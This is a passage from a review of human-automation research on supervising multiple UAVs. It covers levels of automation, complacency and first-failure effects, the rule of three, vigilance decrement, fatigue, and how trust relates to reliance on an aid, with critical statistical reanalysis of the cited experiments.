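The active group did worst in the busy session, although its members could ignore the computer's recommendations. When the computer highlighted a future bottleneck, they could ask their commanders to postpone a target. Approval was almost certain 15 minutes before the deadline but impossible at the deadline itself. Operators kept asking for delays until the last moment, while other UAVs waited.

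The recommendations were also imperfect because each dealt with only one conflict in the schedule, and following it could create another later. This is a different kind of imperfection from a miss or a false alarm. The display also highlighted all predicted bottlenecks in the same way, although those predicted for the next five minutes were very likely to happen and those 10 or 15 minutes away were much less likely. The operators knew that the distant predictions were less reliable, but according to Cummings and Mitchell, under pressure they treated all the predicted bottlenecks as equally likely and tried to perfect the whole schedule at once.

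Cummings and Mitchell contrast this result with the success of consent in Ruff, Narayanan and Draper's study, because they regard their active level as the nearest equivalent to consent. But the active aid only gave advice and never carried out a recommendation that the operator had approved. The MIT experiment left out the level at which it would have done so. The two studies tested different levels of automation, so their results do not conflict. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the active group's problems may be specific to their design, which did not limit how many bottlenecks it highlighted or how far ahead.

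### An aid that operators can switch off

An operator who controls when an aid is on might avoid both its interruptions and its errors. *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (Prabhala and Gallimore, 2004) tested this with 12 people who supervised three UAVs and identified targets in sensor images as friend or enemy. The aid's labels were right 50% or 75% of the time. Each mission lasted just under six minutes, with the aid always on, always off, or under the participant's control.

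People identified significantly more targets correctly when they could switch the aid on and off. The detailed results are for the 50% aid.

| | Correct | Not identified | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid always off | 89.7% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Aid always on, aid right | 86.1% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| Aid always on, aid wrong | 85.2% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| Switchable aid, while on | 96.2% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Switchable aid, while off | 96.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |

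(The last two rows follow the paper's text. Its diagram labels the same two groups of results as cases where the aid was right and cases where it was wrong.)

Participants in Prabhala and Gallimore's study apparently judged the images for themselves, which is the best policy when an aid is right only half the time. With 12 people and 18 targets each, the percentages correspond to 93 correct answers out of 108 when the aid was right and 92 out of 108 when it was wrong. People who followed the aid blindly would have failed whenever it was wrong, so these results are evidence against Prabhala and Gallimore's suggestion that people may trust an aid too much when it is always on. Participants still did slightly worse than with no aid at all, perhaps because the labels distracted them.

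It is also unclear whether the switch itself caused the improvement. People got 96% right while the switchable aid was off, compared with 90% in the manual missions, although the job was the same. The aid cannot have caused that difference directly. People may have been more motivated when they felt in control. They may also have had more practice by then, which cannot be ruled out because the paper does not give the order of the missions.

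The comparison between the 50% and 75% aids has a more serious flaw. People identified more targets correctly with the better aid, but the targets had changed too. With the 50% aid, each UAV met three friendly and three enemy targets, and with the 75% aid it met two friendly and four enemy ones. Someone who called every target an enemy would have been right 50% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. The improvement could come from the aid, from the mix of targets, or from both. (No aid can be right on exactly 75% of 18 targets, either, so its actual accuracy must have been a little different in any single mission.)

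### Agents that label targets

A larger experiment varied how much four UAVs did for one operator. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) had 49 people fly four five-minute missions each and analysed the results of 41. In each mission, the UAVs photographed people on the ground, who had to be labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant had to choose the enemy-free route for a supply convoy.

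Each mission used a different arrangement. In the *manual* condition, the UAVs took the pictures and the participant did all the labelling. In *advice*, the software suggested a label, which the participant still had to select. In *consent*, the software had already selected the label, and the participant only had to click to confirm it. In the condition that Rebensky and colleagues call *veto*, the software labelled the target and filed it as solved, and the participant could only change the label afterwards. This differs from management by exception, which would have let the participant stop the label beforehand. Correcting a label later can work well because a wrong label does no harm until someone acts on it, but the same arrangement would be useless for a weapon.

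The agents were imperfect in every mission. They missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two of the 24 they found. Participants knew to expect roughly 90% reliability for each task.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload rating | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress rating | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
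| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and correction afterwards gave significantly better identification, lower workload and less distress than manual control or advice. The two did not differ reliably. Advice hardly helped. People still had to examine each picture and select a label, and they rated advice as significantly less effective than having no suggestions.

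Much of the improvement in accuracy came from the software agents. If the scores cover all 26 targets, a participant who did nothing in the correction condition would have scored 22, or 85%. The average was about 23, so participants typically reduced the agents' four errors to about three. People working by hand did about as well as the agents would have done alone.

Four people chose a wrong route under manual control, and nobody did with advice. Rebensky and colleagues take this as a sign that advice and consent keep people more involved in the decision. Too few people chose wrong routes to support this, since even the largest difference, four against none, gives *p* = 0.125 in an exact test for paired data.

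The researchers also removed six people whose trust ratings or number of manually taken pictures were extreme. Removing them makes the averages steadier, but people who depend on an aid far too much or far too little are the most important ones to keep in a study of over-reliance. Despite the title, every participant worked with agents presented as teammates, with names such as Maverick and Stryker, so the experiment cannot show whether people treat a teammate differently from a tool.

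### Advice that the operator cannot check

An operator can usually check a friend-or-enemy label against the picture, but the screen often shows no right answer for advice about how to run a mission. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, built an aid that gives such advice to one operator directing six simulated drones in a search for missing people. It ranks possible actions by their expected effect on the rest of the mission and shows the top three. It may recommend dealing with a particular alert or a stuck drone, or changing the confidence level required for the drones to report a possible person.

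Forty people took part in two batches. Barr and colleagues trained the aid on variations of examples of how operators in the first batch behaved. People in the second batch searched both with and without the aid, for 20 minutes at a time, and earned 15 cents for each person they found. They followed a high share of its recommendations, and the team performed significantly better with it.

This is good evidence that imperfect advice can help in a demanding multi-UAV task, but a high acceptance rate does not show whether people relied on the aid appropriately. To test whether changing the confidence thresholds was a good idea, Barr and colleagues simulated 30 versions of a mission for each recorded operator. They raised the thresholds in a third of the versions, lowered them in another third and left them unchanged in the rest. An operator in the middle of a search sees only one version, so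 if they raise the threshold and find four people, they cannot know whether they would otherwise have found five.

Researchers have no perfect strategic aid for comparison, because computing the best possible sequence of actions would take too long. They can insert wrong labels into a simulation and count how many operators accept them, but with strategic advice they would first have to establish which recommendations were wrong. An operator who accepts a poor recommendation may never find out that it was poor.

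Checking an aid's recommendation may use up the time the aid was meant to save. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise a US Air Force experiment in which people planned new routes for one or three UAVs. They took longer when the planning was highly automated, because they checked the imperfect aid's work. An interface that shows the reasons for a route may make checking faster.

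### Which errors each level hides

Under manual control, nobody checks the operator's actions for slips. Mitchell and colleagues think the manual group made the most wrongful strikes partly because its members coped with the workload by scanning their displays in a fixed pattern. The pattern became so automatic that they could fire on a target out of habit after the order had changed. A machine that required confirmation might have interrupted the habit, provided that it had received the new order.

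Operators who rely on an aid's advice can miss errors that its display does not show. Users of the passive and active timelines at MIT often watched little else, and many sent UAVs through threat areas that were visible on the map. Some tried to fire because the timeline showed that a target was due, when the aircraft was actually circling somewhere else. The timeline showed the schedule correctly but could not show that the UAV was in the wrong place. The manual group looked at the map more because it had to keep comparing its table with the clock on the map display.

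In Rebensky and colleagues' experiment, participants left a larger share of mislabelled targets uncorrected when the software asked for consent than when it gave advice, and the share was larger still when they could only correct its decisions afterwards. This increase is to be expected from the work each mode requires. With advice, participants have to select the wrong label themselves, whereas with consent it is already selected and they can approve it with one click. With correction afterwards, a wrong label stands unless they open a case that the software has marked as solved. The paper's discussion section contradicts its results section by crediting consent with the most corrections.

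Targets that the agents failed to photograph followed a different pattern. People found more of them with advice or consent than under manual control, presumably because labelling took less of their attention. They found the fewest with correction afterwards, even though they rated their workload lowest in that condition. Rebensky and colleagues give no significance tests for these error rates, and each mission contained only two errors of each kind, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

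Under management by exception, the operator has limited time to notice an error. If the machine's plan is out of date, the machine gives the same 30-second warning before a forbidden strike as before a legitimate one. To catch the error, the operator has to connect the warning with a message that arrived earlier in another window. This becomes harder as the number of UAVs grows, and operators have less reason to expect such errors when they are rare.

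Real control stations will probably mix these arrangements, which creates another kind of error. In another of the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarise, people first assigned new tasks to UAVs and then changed their routes. They completed both jobs faster when the two were automated to a similar degree. Performance was also better with similar levels in a follow-up with a heavier workload, and Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to *mode errors*, in which people act on a mistaken belief about what the automation is set to do. Those experiments did not involve weapons, with which the same confusion could do far more harm. An operator who has spent an hour approving routes one by one may wait for a request to approve a strike, even though the machine is set to fire unless someone objects.

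## Monitoring automation that almost never fails

Most of the aids in UAV experiments make errors often enough for people to learn what to expect from them. But Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, point out that in many workplaces operators seldom see their automation fail. The longer an aid works without an error, the less reason its operator seems to have to check it, and the more likely the operator is to overlook the first error when it comes. This is the *first-failure effect*. (The name has a second meaning. *Learning From the Slips of Others* uses it for the strong influence that a person's first experience of a failure has on how they use the aid afterwards.)

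### The complacency experiments

The idea goes back to *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any malfunction the automation missed. The automation's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people it stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, and for others it alternated between the two every ten minutes.

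After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent, and described their results as the first empirical evidence that such complacency harms performance.

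This result differs somewhat from the first-failure effect because the automation failed repeatedly. The experiment also compared constant with changing reliability, rather than high with low. The alternating schedule may have helped simply because each period of low reliability gave people new errors to notice.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants were better at catching an agent's hidden defects right after a visible failure, but the advantage shrank if the agent did even one thing correctly in between. One participant, after learning that a task had failed, suspected a trap in the questions and checked the next round more thoroughly. If UAV operators behave similarly, an aid that errs once a month will not keep them alert.

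A later experiment, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), gave people only one automation failure to catch. One group did all three flight tasks at once, another only monitored the engine, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People doing all three tasks were worse at catching the automation's single failure than at catching engine malfunctions without automation. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of the half hour than in the last ten.

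The group with the simple task showed the same decline, while the group that only monitored the engine did equally well early and late. The decline in the simple task suggests that people can become less watchful late in a session even when they have nothing else to do. An operator may therefore miss a late failure because of tiredness or boredom rather than increased trust in the automation.

### One miss and one false alarm in 40 minutes

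In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) used a task closer to UAV supervision. Seventy-three people spent 40 minutes monitoring three sensor feeds that automation was searching. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm.

Of the participants, 34% (about 25 people) correctly identified the miss, while 67% (about 49) identified the false alarm. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since a standard test for paired data gives a *p* below 0.01 even under the least favourable assumption about how many people caught both errors.

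The cause of the difference is harder to identify because there was only one error of each kind. The target that the automation missed may have been difficult to see. All 73 people had the automation, so the experiment does not show how many would have found that target unaided. If 90% would have, the automation greatly impaired their search, but if only 40% would have, it did little harm. Whichever error came second was also not the first failure for anyone who had noticed the earlier one.

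Eye tracking showed that people who caught the false alarm had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes centred on it than those who did not. People who caught the failures also looked at the centre feed for longer and returned to it significantly more often. These differences could mean that they were checking the automation more carefully. But the two-minute window includes the minute after the error, when someone who has just caught a false alarm has good reason to look around for other errors. The more complex scanning may therefore be a result of catching the error as well as a cause.

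Trust fell among people who detected the failures and rose among those who did not. As far as the second group knew, the automation was still working perfectly. This could create a feedback loop in which people who check little notice few errors, trust the automation more, and check even less.

The last step in that loop is uncertain, because more trust does not always mean less checking. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic with an aid that handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly. When a student's trust was above their own average, they later resolved more of the conflicts the aid missed. But the group's previous study found that people stepped in more slowly after their trust rose. In the newer experiment, six failures in an hour and a half gave students chances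 to correct their trust, which an operator with a nearly perfect aid rarely gets.

### Why a miss is harder to notice

With a false alarm, the operator has a specific alert to check, but to catch a miss, the operator must be searching the right feed while the target is in view and recognise it.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose an operator always looks when the aid signals, and judges correctly 70% of the time whatever they are looking at. When there is no signal, they search the right feed in time on half of the occasions. They will catch 70% of the false alarms but only

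0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of the misses.

These numbers were chosen to resemble Foroughi and colleagues' results, so they are not evidence about what the participants did. But they show that people could overlook twice as many misses as false alarms without trusting the aid blindly. An operator who searched the same way without an aid would also have a 35% chance of finding the target, so the aid would have done no harm.

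The failure of a third of participants to catch the false alarm needs a different explanation, because the signal had given them something to check. Some may have accepted the signal without looking at the picture, and others may have looked and believed the aid anyway. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central part. A detection rate cannot distinguish these two groups, but eye tracking can if researchers analyse where each person was looking when the signal came.

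### Three displays with different reliability

People also overlook more misses than false alarms when errors are common. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) had 96 people monitor three automated displays side by side, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Participants overlooked misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. In the later experiment, where errors were rare, the ratio was 2, with 66% of participants overlooking the miss and 33% the false alarm.

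Participants caught fewer errors when their workload was high, but a display's reliability had little effect on how well they detected its failures. They also spread their attention roughly equally across the three displays throughout the experiment. Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as *system-wide trust*, in which people judge a set of automated displays as a whole instead of one by one. Jackson similarly found that an unreliable drone led people to distrust a perfectly reliable one.

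Spreading attention equally can be inefficient. Suppose the three displays handle 100 cases each and make 30, 15 and 5 errors. An operator has time to check 30 of the 300 cases and recognises every error they check. They will find five errors on average if they check ten cases on each display (3 + 1.5 + 0.5), but nine if they check 30 cases on the least reliable one. By that standard, an operator who divides attention equally relies too much on the worst display and too little on the best.

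To do better, the operator has to know which display makes more errors. An operator who notices only some of the errors will take a long time to learn this from experience, so telling them would help.

System-wide trust might protect against the first-failure effect. An operator who treats all three displays alike may keep checking a nearly perfect one because the others make errors. The 2019 experiment did not test this, since its best display was still wrong in 5% of cases.

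### What an error-free record proves

If an aid is wrong with probability *e* in each case, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A common way to find the highest plausible error rate after such a run is to ask which value of *e* would make the run only 5% likely:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *e* ≈ 3 / *n*.

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 correct cases, an error rate of up to about 3% is still plausible, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An operator would need to see about 3,000 correct cases in a row to lower that limit to 0.1%.

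When targets are rare, a good record also provides weaker evidence about misses than about false alarms. If one image in a hundred contains a target and the aid handles 1,000 images without error, it has correctly ignored 990 empty images, so it probably gives false alarms on no more than about 0.3% of empty images. But it has found only ten targets. An aid that misses 26% of targets would still find ten in a row about 5% of the time, so the operator cannot rule out a miss rate that high.

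The rule also assumes that the operator would have noticed any error. If they notice only 34% of misses, as in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment, the limit becomes

3 / (0.34 × *n*).

If an operator notices no misses in 100 targets, a miss rate of nearly 9% is still plausible, about three times as high as the simple rule gives. Operators who check less should therefore conclude less from seeing no misses, but Foroughi and colleagues found that trust rose among the people who had overlooked the errors.

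Past cases are also a poor guide if conditions change. A detector that has worked perfectly over open desert may miss vehicles under trees, and an operator who knows this has reason to check more over forest. People can adjust to such information. In Bowden and colleagues' air traffic simulation, the automation missed a single conflict, and participants were told how reliable to expect it to be. They were better at detecting the failure if they expected low reliability when it occurred. Their trust had nevertheless grown during the error-free period before the failure.

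### When checking less is the right choice

Checking a nearly perfect aid takes time the operator could spend on other work. The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without knowing how often an ideal operator would check. Even an ideal operator monitoring several displays will miss failures that happen while they are rightly looking at something else.

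According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers have often measured complacency only by whether people missed an error or took too long to detect it, which doesn't show whether they should have checked more.

For a simple task, the best checking rate can be calculated. Suppose a gauge fault stays visible for a time *T*, and the aid fails to announce λ faults per hour. Looking at the gauge costs *c*, and overlooking a fault costs *M*. If the operator looks at regular intervals of *T* or longer, each look has a chance of about λ × *T* of finding an unannounced fault. Looking is therefore worthwhile when

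λ × *T* × *M* > *c*.

Looking more often than once every *T* catches no additional faults, because one look per interval already catches them all. So the ideal operator looks once every *T* if the inequality holds and never looks if it doesn't. For faults that last 30 seconds, as in the Illinois simulator, the best policy is as follows.

| Unannounced faults | If overlooking one costs as much as 1,000 looks | If overlooking one costs as much as 100,000 looks |
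|---|---|---|
| One per hour | Look every 30 seconds | Look every 30 seconds |
| One per 100 hours | Never look | Look every 30 seconds |
| One per 1,000 hours | Never look | Never look |

Never looking at the gauge could be the best choice or a serious mistake, depending on the aid's error rate and how much a fault matters. The operator may not know which row applies. By the rule of three, even 300 hours without an unannounced fault would not rule out a rate of one every 100 hours. If missing a fault would have very serious consequences, it makes sense to keep looking, although most operators would probably have stopped long before 300 hours.

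*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of analysis to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds that the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. The same is true in the gauge example, as long as looking is worthwhile at all.

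When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation received higher penalties for their monitoring. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. This seriously challenges the usual interpretation of the complacency experiments, though it depends on the penalties set in the model. A laboratory simulation provides no natural basis for setting the penalty for an overlooked malfunction, and a higher penalty could make the same behaviour look careless.

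Two results count against the idea that people check less in order to do their other tasks better. In Bowden and colleagues' experiment, automation reduced participants' workload, but they felt less engaged and did no better on the tasks that were not automated. Wickens and colleagues' pilots looked at the gauges less when they had a perfect alert, but they did not find more of the camouflaged targets. People may instead check less to save effort, which is not necessarily a mistake on a long shift.

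### What a test of over-reliance would have to measure

In Foroughi and colleagues' later experiment, most people overlooked the one target that a nearly perfect aid missed. To show that these participants relied on the aid too much, researchers would need to know how many people find the same target in the same feeds without an aid. They would also need to vary which target the aid misses and when, so that the result did not depend on one hard-to-see object or one moment in the session.

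Measuring how people respond to a first failure requires many participants, because each person can experience only one. If 34% of people find the target with the aid and 50% find it without, a study would need about 145 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Giving each person ten failures would reduce the number of participants needed, but from the second failure onwards the study would measure how people use an aid they may already know is fallible.

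Even a large difference between the groups would show only that the aid made people worse at finding that target. They might have gained more on their other tasks than they lost. Researchers would therefore have to measure all of the operator's work and decide in advance how much each part matters, for example by paying participants for targets found and other tasks completed. They would also have to tell participants roughly how often the aid errs, or judge them by the error rate they could reasonably have inferred from its record. With the importance of each task and the expected error rate fixed, researchers could calculate how often a person ought to check.

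Researchers could then use the eye tracker to measure how often each person checked before the first error, since noticing an error could change where the person looks afterwards. They should also separate people who never looked at the missed target from those who looked at it without recognising it. Someone in the second group may have checked as often as they should have, and telling them to trust the aid less would not help them recognise the target.

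## How fatigue, stress and trust change dependence on an aid

An operator who checks an aid carefully at the start of a shift may not do so two hours later. Fatigue, stress and workload can change how people use an aid even if the aid stays the same. Trust can change too, though not always in the same direction as behaviour.

### The vigilance decrement

People who watch for rare signals tend to detect fewer of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*, and in standard laboratory tasks most of it appears within the first 20 to 30 minutes. According to the resource theory developed by Joel Warm and others, sustained attention gradually uses up a limited supply of mental resources, so performance should decline more on tasks that need more attention.

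UAV operators switch between several tasks, which might slow the decline. Gunn and colleagues (2005) found a decline in a simulated target search that lasted about half an hour. Parsons and colleagues (2007) found none in a follow-up where people could destroy a threat with the mouse after detecting it, perhaps because acting on the threats kept them involved.

Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, gives two opposing predictions about how fatigue affects an operator's use of an aid. The first is that tired people lower their standards to save effort, so they rely on the aid more. In a driving simulator, for example, fatigued drivers were more likely to switch on optional automation, although it did not improve their driving. The second is that tired people lack the attention to monitor and manage an aid, so they start to ignore it, especially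 if they think it is unreliable.

Both predictions concern *passive fatigue*, which comes from long monitoring with little to do. Long, demanding work causes *active fatigue*, which has harmed performance less in driving simulators.

### Two hours with four UAVs

In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016) studied how fatigue and reliability interact. They had 131 psychology students each supervise four UAVs in a two-hour simulated mission. The tasks required attention only about twice a minute, so that passive fatigue would set in.

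Two surveillance tasks had top priority, with 60 images each. In the easier one, students counted green diamonds among other green shapes, and the aid highlighted one of eight possible answers. In the harder one, the aid marked supposed enemy tanks with red squares and recommended whether to authorise a strike. Students had to check the marks, but friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in proportions and gun barrels. They had 30 seconds to confirm or change each diamond recommendation and 20 seconds for each tank recommendation.

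The aid's recommendations were right 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64. Students with the better aid were more accurate on both tasks. The table shows how much each group's accuracy changed from its first 15 minutes, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small change and 0.8 a large one.

| Minutes | Diamonds, 86.7% aid | Diamonds, 60% aid | Tanks, 86.7% aid | Tanks, 60% aid |
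|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.49 | −0.95 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | +0.37 | −0.28 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.81 | −1.05 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | +0.18 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | +0.28 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

Students with the 60% aid got worse at the tank task after 45 minutes and stayed worse for an hour. Those with the better aid declined for a shorter time, and neither group showed a lasting decline in counting diamonds. This fits resource theory's prediction that performance declines more on the more demanding task, but the decline began later than in typical vigilance experiments. The researchers suggest that the light workload used up the students' resources slowly.

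Accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes. The students could see on the map that the aircraft were nearing the ends of their routes, and probably made a final effort. If so, they could still do the task well, and accuracy had declined earlier partly because they had lost motivation.

Some of the changes in performance over time may be due to the difficulty of the images rather than fatigue. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images per task, so a few difficult ones could lower its average. Both groups counted diamonds less accurately at 15–30 and 45–60 minutes than in between, which probably reflects differences between the images more than changes in alertness. Difficult tank images could also have hurt the group with the poorer aid more, because its members had to correct more of the aid's mistakes. Unless students saw the images in different orders, the experiment cannot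 fully separate the effects of time on task from those of image difficulty.

### Why people agreed with the aid less over time

The researchers measured dependence as the share of recommendations that students confirmed. Over the two hours, dependence fell in both groups on the tank task, more steeply with the 60% aid, but showed no clear trend on the diamond task. The decline on the tank task contradicts the prediction that tired people save effort by relying on the aid. The researchers suggest that judging the aid's recommendations is an extra task and that the students dropped it as they tired.

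However, agreeing with an aid is not the same as depending on it. Suppose a student ignores the aid completely and chooses correctly between two options with probability *a*, while the aid is right with probability *r*. If their errors are independent, the student will still agree with the aid in a share of cases equal to

*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*).

| | Student right 90% of the time | Student right 70% of the time |
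|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the 86.7% aid | 79% | 65% |
| Agreement with the 60% aid | 58% | 54% |

Agreement can therefore fall just because students make more mistakes. This cannot fully explain the results, because it predicts a steeper fall with the better aid, and the experiment found the opposite. But it still affects the researchers' conclusion that students depended on the aid too much at first and too little by the end, because they compared agreement with reliability to reach it. Someone who ignores an aid that is right 60% of the time, and is right 70% of the time themselves, will agree with it in only 54% of cases but will be more accurate than if they had followed it. The same person would be less accurate if they ignored the 86.7% aid than if they followed it.

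It is also uncertain whether fatigue caused the change. The students reported feeling much less engaged after the mission, by 1.3 standard deviations, but the least engaged students depended on the aid no more or less than the others. The students may instead have learned how often the aid was wrong, which would also explain why dependence fell more with the poorer aid. Giving some students a long break halfway through would help distinguish fatigue from learning, because they would recover from fatigue but still remember the aid's errors.

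### Distress, personality and gaming experience

In the same experiment, personality questionnaires did not predict how accurately students worked or how much they depended on the aid. Neurotic students reported more distress and conscientious ones less, but only distress itself was related to performance. With the 60% aid, more distressed students were less accurate on the tank task. With the better aid, they tended to be slightly more accurate. The researchers also report that distressed students left more images unprocessed, though their results table shows the opposite.

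Lin used the same two surveillance tasks in a one-hour mission with 101 students and an aid that was 80% correct. Students who reported more distress after the mission had been less accurate on both tasks, with correlations of −0.27 for diamonds and −0.39 for tanks. The relationship was stronger when students had many other tasks to do. Distress reported before the mission did not reliably predict accuracy. The mission may have upset some students and made them perform worse, or they may have felt distressed because they were doing badly.

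Lin found some links with personality. When demand was high, more conscientious students agreed with the aid less (a correlation of −0.37 on the tank task). Lin interprets this as a misplaced wish to take control personally. The result needs replicating, because only nine of the 90 correlations that Lin reports between personality and performance were significant, and chance alone would produce four or five. In the two-hour experiment, the number of significant correlations did not exceed chance.

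Students who rated themselves as experts at action games were more accurate on the tank task (a correlation of 0.37) and left fewer images unopened. They also agreed with the aid more, but people who judge images better will agree more often with an aid that is usually right, even if they ignore it. Men were more accurate than women (79.5% against 73.1%), but the difference was no longer significant once Lin controlled for gaming experience. Games may teach people to divide their attention, or people who are already good at this may enjoy games more. If the second explanation is right, recruiting gamers might help, but giving operators games to play would not.

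### Workload and the easiest response

Lin also varied how busy the students were. The low-demand mission had six events a minute and the high-demand one had 14. The extra events were secondary tasks, such as answering radio calls, so the number of surveillance images stayed the same.

| | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0–100) | 46.2 | 57.1 |
| Accuracy, both surveillance tasks | 80.9% | 77.1% |
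| Images never opened, average per task | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| Agreement with the aid, tank task | 75.4% | 70.5% |

Lin concludes that students stopped using a fairly good aid when they most needed it. Accepting every recommendation would indeed have made them right 80% of the time on the tank task, instead of about 76%. But half of the students worked under management by consent, where an image that timed out counted as not following the aid. Some of the drop in agreement may therefore come from images they had no time to open.

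The other half of the students worked under management by exception. Lin's formula for this group has no separate category for images that timed out, so the aid's automatic action apparently counted as agreement. These students also left more images unopened, so the scoring may partly explain why they seemed to depend on the aid more (75.6% agreement against 72.8%).

Workload had the opposite effect in an experiment with a simulated ground robot. Forty-eight participants searched the robot's video for insurgents and had to accept or reject each classification an aid made of the people in view. The aid was right 55%, 75% or 93% of the time. Participants with the 55% aid accepted an average of 7.4 classifications when they only had to search, and 8.5 when they also had to respond to radio commands.

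The researchers call this over-reliance, but the numbers do not establish it. The 55% aid made seven errors, so it must have made about 15 or 16 classifications, of which eight or nine were right. A perfect operator would have accepted only the right ones. The number of acceptances does not show whether the additional acceptances were correct, and search performance did not change significantly. The published statistics also imply that this analysis covered only 36 of the 48 people.

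In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators could hand any of four tasks over to automation. They were more likely to follow a prompt to switch it on when their workload was higher. The more they used the automation, the better they performed, but they did not rate their workload as any lower.

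The results of the three experiments may be consistent with each other if busy people choose whatever takes the least effort. Under management by consent, the easiest thing is to leave an image alone, which counts as not using the aid. If people must press "accept" or "reject", accepting takes less thought than looking for a mistake. Following a prompt to automate a whole task saves even more work. If this is right, workload can raise or lower dependence, depending on whether the easiest response uses the aid. None of the three experiments tested this directly.

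### Where trust ratings and behaviour diverge

The radio task changed how often people accepted the 55% aid's classifications, but not how much they said they trusted the aid or how reliable they thought it was. People also judged reliability poorly. On average, they estimated the 55% aid at 60%, the 75% aid at 64% and the 93% aid at 84%, and the difference between the first two estimates was not statistically significant.

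In Lin's experiment, students' trust in each aid was almost unrelated to how often they agreed with it, with correlations of 0.12 for diamonds and 0.09 for tanks. The analysis included about 95 students, enough to detect a strong relationship. Ranes and colleagues also found that trust ratings did not predict how much aviators used their automation, which they call a "belief-behavior gap". Their result is weaker evidence because a study of 17 people could miss even a fairly strong relationship.

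Trust may be more closely related to where people look. Sato, Inman and colleagues had people monitor a system with the help of automation. Those with more *performance-based trust*, which is trust based on what the automation does, looked at the monitoring task less often. Trust based on how the automation works or why its designers built it had no such relationship.

In *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 people track a target by hand and monitor a system with the help of a signal that was 70% reliable. Over three sessions, the participants' performance-based trust rose and they looked at the monitoring task less. It made no difference whether the researchers had described the aid as automation or as a more independent machine.

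Sato, Chancey and Yamani suggest that experience can help people match their trust to what the system can do. The aid was no more reliable in the third session than in the first, so that would be true here only if people had trusted it too little at first. The rise in trust also may not be why people looked less. They could have been tired, or practice could have taught them to read the display at a glance.

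Trust in an aid that is 70% reliable does not always grow. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM* (Yamani, 2025) describes an experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which trust rose only among people whose aid was perfect. The aid's errors lowered compliance, which is how people respond to a signal, partly by lowering trust. Trust did not explain the errors' effect on reliance, which is what people do when there is no signal.

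### Detecting too much trust from eye movements

Questionnaires interrupt the operator and measure trust only occasionally, so some researchers hope to infer it from eye movements. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) showed people alerts about suspicious targets on a map and asked them to accept or reject each one. The alerts were 50%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants knew the level. They rated their trust after every six decisions.

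Wang and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model to estimate from eye movements whether trust was too high, too low or about right for the aid's reliability. The most useful measures were how long the eyes rested on one point, how long they took to jump to the next, and the ratio between resting and jumping. They consider the method effective.

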